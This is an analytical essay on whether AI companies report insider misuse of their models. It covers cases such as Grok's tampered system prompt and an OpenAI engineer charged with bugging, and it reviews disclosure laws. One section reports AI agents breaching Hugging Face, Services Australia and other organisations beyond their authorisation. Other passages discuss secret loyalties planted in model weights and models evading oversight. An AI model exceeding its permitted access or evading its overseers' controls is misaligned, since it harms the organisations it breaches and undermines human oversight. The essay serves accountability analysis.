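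Defenders of AI companies mainly reply that the companies already publish findings that damage them. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two of OpenAI's models, especially around misuse, and that models from both companies struggled with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI found that Claude models did less well on some tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic has since disclosed that classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms, a failure no outsider seems to have known about.

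These disclosures refute the claim that companies hide everything embarrassing. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that companies avoid implicating senior staff, because the first was about models and the second was about a broken control that left contractors unsupervised. But critics can't keep narrowing the claim each time a company admits something. If they accept that Anthropic was candid about its models and contractors, they should say in advance which disclosure about an executive would change their minds.

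## What incidents and disclosure rules show

No AI company is known to have reported that one of its own leaders misused its models, which is the disclosure that would do most to change critics' minds. The known incidents show whether companies report misuse by more junior people before anyone else does, and whether they are more open about misbehaving models than about misuse by insiders.

### Five cases of misuse from within

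At least five known cases fit the definition of misuse from within, though one fits only partly. The earliest was at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with code in a model-training project in June and July 2024 over a grievance about resources. The company dismissed the intern in August but appears to have said nothing publicly until October, when posts about the case spread on Chinese social media. It then confirmed the dismissal (Fortune, 2024).

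By that time people online were claiming that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. If ByteDance's own figure is right, its silence left room for claims that greatly overstated the damage.

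Two more cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In both, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with a user's message. In February 2025, users of Musk's social network X noticed that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that "an employee pushed the change because they thought it would help" (The Decoder, 2025) and that xAI had reversed it once users complained.

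Babuschkin blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). eWeek reported that he also said xAI's code reviewers had missed the change and Musk was never involved.

The same control failed again three months later. On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's statistics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with first documenting the behaviour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining. xAI then said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on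 14 May. Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an xAI employee.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process "was circumvented" this time, so reviewers hadn't simply overlooked the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on employees who edit them and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say what had happened to those responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

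The fourth case is the most serious allegation against an individual, and no court has decided it. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into a television in a conference room that executives used. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes what followed. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications. His lawyer disputes that he was working for Saudi Arabia, noting that prosecutors have not charged him as a foreign agent. A judge at first kept him in custody, but he was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

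The hidden microphone case belongs on the list, if it does, because of how the engineer, Alfozan, allegedly prepared, since hiding a microphone is not itself misuse of a model. Prosecutors say that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, questions any customer could have asked. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes a court filing that alleges he also used an AI tool reserved for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. If this is true, he used an internal model, unavailable to customers, for a purpose that his employer would never have authorised.

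The last case is that of the contractors who obtained an access key to Anthropic's models, which the company disclosed in August 2026.

In the table, delay means the time between the company's discovery of the problem and its first public statement.

| Case | Who acted, according to the company or prosecutors | Who found it | Who made it public first | Delay | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
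| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern | Unclear | Social media users | Seven weeks or more | ByteDance, which then went to court |
| xAI, February 2025 | An employee | Users of X | Users of X | About a day | xAI |
| xAI, May 2025 | An employee | Users of X and a reporter | Users of X and a reporter | Less than two days | xAI |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An engineer | OpenAI's security staff | Prosecutors and OpenAI, on the same day | 13 days | OpenAI and the FBI |
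| Anthropic, 2026 | Vendors' contractors | Unclear | Anthropic | Unknown | No outside investigator named |

### Information, trade secrets and models

In 2026 OpenAI also fired an employee who had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, then head of the company's applications business, told staff in an internal message. The public learned of the firing from a Wired report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes. A spokesperson then confirmed that company policy forbids such trading, but OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that some prediction markets have courted people with inside information.

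This was misuse of information, so it doesn't count towards the disclosure share, but it is still useful evidence about how OpenAI communicates. The company had completed an investigation, identified a broken rule and written an account that didn't name the employee. Privacy therefore can't fully explain why it kept the account internal, although an employer may reasonably see little public interest in one person's bets.

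The count also excludes the dismissal of the three safety researchers. In an open letter on 8 October, they denied breaking the rules and said they had worked with outside experts as part of their jobs, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*. OpenAI has not published its full findings or said which rules it thinks they broke. The researchers told The Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled.

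Theft of trade secrets is a separate category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google employee who had allegedly taken confidential AI files while secretly working for two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding was an insider, but he copied documents rather than misusing or altering a model. At his trial, a jury heard the evidence and his lawyers could challenge it, whereas in the two Grok cases the public has only xAI's account of its own investigation.

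### The disclosure share

The contractor case at Anthropic is the only one of the five (20%) that the company involved clearly made public first.

OpenAI might deserve credit for a second disclosure. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) points out that the complaint against Alfozan did not name the company. OpenAI identified itself in a statement on the day the court unsealed the complaint. But that statement described how OpenAI had used its models to trace the device to an employee. Prosecutors revealed the alleged misuse of an internal AI tool, which is the part of the case that fits the definition of misuse from within. It would therefore be generous to count this as the company's own disclosure.

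The result changes a great deal with each of these decisions:

| Cases counted | Disclosed first by the company | Known cases | Disclosure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| All five, with credit to OpenAI for its same-day statement | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Without the OpenAI engineer | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| All five, plus the prediction-market case | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only | 1 | 2 | 50% |

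The five cases show that AI companies are sometimes, but not always, the first to report misuse by their staff. They don't show that companies usually hide such misuse, or that Anthropic is more honest than xAI. Even if the cases were a random sample, one in five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (the exact 95% interval for a proportion). They aren't a random sample, and the true number of cases is unknown.

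### Why these cases became known

The Grok cases became known because the changes affected a public product. Users could get Grok to reveal its instructions, and anyone on X could see it bring up South Africa in reply to a picture of a dog. An employee who used an unreleased model to profile a journalist would leave no such evidence for users to find. The known cases therefore probably over-represent public tampering and under-represent private use of internal models.

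Some tampering with public products is hard to see too. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder notes that xAI could have changed the answers in other ways, such as by training the model further. Such a change would not necessarily be misuse, since a company may retrain its product openly and for good reasons. But publishing prompts, as xAI promised to do, would not reveal a secret loyalty in the model's weights. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about the other methods.

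Both Grok changes also suited Musk, the company's owner. One shielded him from criticism, and the other promoted a subject he had often raised. The Decoder suspected that Grok was following his political direction. xAI blamed an employee each time, and none of these accounts contains evidence that Musk ordered either change. Grok's behaviour can't show whether he did, because an employee who guessed what he wanted would produce the same prompt as one who received an instruction. Records of who wrote, requested and approved each change might show it, but xAI has not published any.

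Outsiders also have reason to be cautious about how well companies detect misuse by insiders. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that staff had raised security concerns with executives and directors since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Anyone who could see the company's main codebase could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where it tests models.

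OpenAI answers that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the shared code does not include model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. But if the sources are right about the past, an engineer reading another team's files may have looked much like one doing an ordinary job. The company would then have been unlikely to notice misuse, and its lack of earlier cases would be little evidence of how its staff behaved.

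### What the delays suggest

There is a good explanation for OpenAI's 13-day wait. An announcement on 1 October could have warned the suspect and deprived the FBI of evidence. After finding the recorder, the company installed a camera in the room, and according to the complaint it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that on 5 October security staff found an unattended bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, which his lawyer says they had booked in advance.

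This supports the view that misuse by employees needs different handling. OpenAI took the case to law enforcement, which could search a home and bring charges, and did not name the engineer in its statement. A threat team that can only read account records would not have found what the search did. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that the search turned up phone photographs of televisions in other OpenAI rooms and electronic parts similar to those in the recorder.

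The case also fits the conflict-of-interest view. OpenAI was the victim, its executives were the targets, and it could credit its own product with the detection. Exposing this employee made the company look competent, much as exposing a Russian influence operation does. A stricter test would be a case in which an employee used OpenAI's models to harm somebody else, the company's controls were at fault, and no prosecutor was about to make the matter public.

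ByteDance's delay is harder to defend. It had already dismissed the intern when the rumours began, so it had no suspect to avoid alerting, and it confirmed the dismissal only after others had described the case. It may have been weighing a lawsuit, but it could have told the public, without identifying the person, that someone had interfered with a training project. At xAI the delays were short because Grok's users had already seen the problem, so the company was deciding how to explain an incident it had little choice but to admit.

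### What companies disclose about their models

Companies have said far more about models that acted without permission in 2026 than about misuse from within, but they were not always the first to disclose those incidents. OpenAI's technical report dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely attackers. METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices, and all three organisations published reports on 26 August.

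On 30 July, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, in incidents going back to April. Hugging Face had drawn attention to this kind of failure two weeks earlier, so it is difficult to say whether Anthropic would have published the same information otherwise.

Disclosure was slower after an incident in Australia. In June an OpenAI model gained non-public access to a system at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI said the model had not reached individual medical records. According to Yeni Şafak, the company found the access in a review after the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have told the Australian government until at least several weeks after the event. The delay arose partly because OpenAI had not noticed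 the access, and a rule requiring prompt notification would not have fixed that.

Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* reports that AI systems were searching about 50 petabytes of data for OpenAI's review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) points out that a notification does not always mean an agent saw confidential information. OpenAI also apologised to Australia and set aside $1 billion in AI credits for the country. Asymmetric Security, an outside firm, published its own analysis of the agents' behaviour.

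No known case of misuse by staff has received comparable treatment. OpenAI let outside researchers into its offices to study misbehaving agents, but no independent party has reviewed its findings about the three dismissed researchers. OpenAI's new framework for public reports covers models that take unauthorised actions, evade oversight or communicate through unapproved channels. The company could publish equivalent information about staff without naming anyone, including how an employee got round a control and how long the company took to notice.

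Who was harmed may explain the contrast between models and people better than embarrassment does. The agents broke into other organisations' systems, so the victims had either already noticed or needed a warning from OpenAI. The intern at ByteDance and the engineer at OpenAI allegedly harmed their employers, and an employer can keep its own losses quiet. Grok's answers reached the public directly, and xAI had to explain them within two days. On this reading, a company discloses an incident soonest when outsiders can already see the damage, whether a person or a model caused it. The case of Anthropic's contractors doesn't fit this pattern, since nobody outside the company seems to have known about it.

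### California's SB 53

Disclosure rules could matter most when the company harmed by misuse is also the only one that knows about it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". An engineer who secretly retrained a model to serve a foreign government would count as an internal party.

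The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what executives might do. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. In such an incident, the model must either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directed a model to hack a rival would be overseeing it, so that misuse would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

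SB 53's incident reporting rules also treat people and models differently. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. If a person alters a model's weights without permission, the developer must report it only if death or bodily injury results. None of the five human cases would meet that condition. A company that caught a secret loyalty before it did any harm wouldn't have to report it either.

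The whistleblower provisions come closer to covering misconduct by a company's leaders. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Officers and directors receive those concerns at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. The law is stronger here than Anthropic's own policy, which has no equivalent provision for complaints about its chief executive. But it protects only concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act itself, so an employee who reported an executive for spying on a journalist would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report crimes.

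The public will learn little about individual cases under this system. Developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. This information resembles the anonymised total that companies could already publish themselves, but it will probably omit most misuse by insiders because the definitions are narrow.

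### The European code and Illinois's audits

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail about insiders. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to protect them against insider threats, including through background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights. It also calls for developers to check training data for tampering, which someone might use to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

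These measures would help against a foreign agent who applied for a job, or an intern with a grievance. They are less suited to a chief executive, who passed any vetting long ago and may supervise the people who run the checks. The code makes a company's management responsible for overseeing risk and has no separate procedure for risks that come from management itself. Signatories send their safety frameworks, model reports and notices of serious incidents mainly to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only summaries with sensitive details removed.

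Illinois's outside audits are due to begin in 2028, which is late if Anthropic is right that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. An audit could cover leaders' conduct if the auditor checks who can waive a control and tests whether staff refuse an improper request from a senior manager. An auditor who only compares a company's practice with its written framework will miss misuse the framework doesn't cover. The public will benefit more if the published result includes the failures the auditor found and not only an overall verdict.

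### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, which could produce results sooner. METR's access at Anthropic includes hardware and internal tools, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI began with a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could share.

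Neither pledge is mainly about misuse by people, but an evaluator inside the company could still learn a lot about it without seeing personnel files. METR could check whether staff have access to a model with no safeguards, whether one employee acting alone can turn off logging, and how long the company keeps the records. Evaluators could also test Anthropic against the aim stated in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which describes safeguards as preventing dangerous use of its models both through its products and "within Anthropic itself".

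These checks would cover leaders only if the evaluators could see which controls an executive can override and whether anyone has done so. The companies could grant that access without revealing model designs or customer data, so the usual commercial reasons for secrecy would not apply. But a pledge is not legally binding, so a company could narrow or end the access after an unwelcome finding. Governments could make the access more durable. Anthropic's proposal on the role of governments was due in December.

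Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, says the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". An embedded evaluator could give employees a sanctioned channel if the evaluator's agreement with the company lets them speak privately about anyone there, including whoever signed the agreement.
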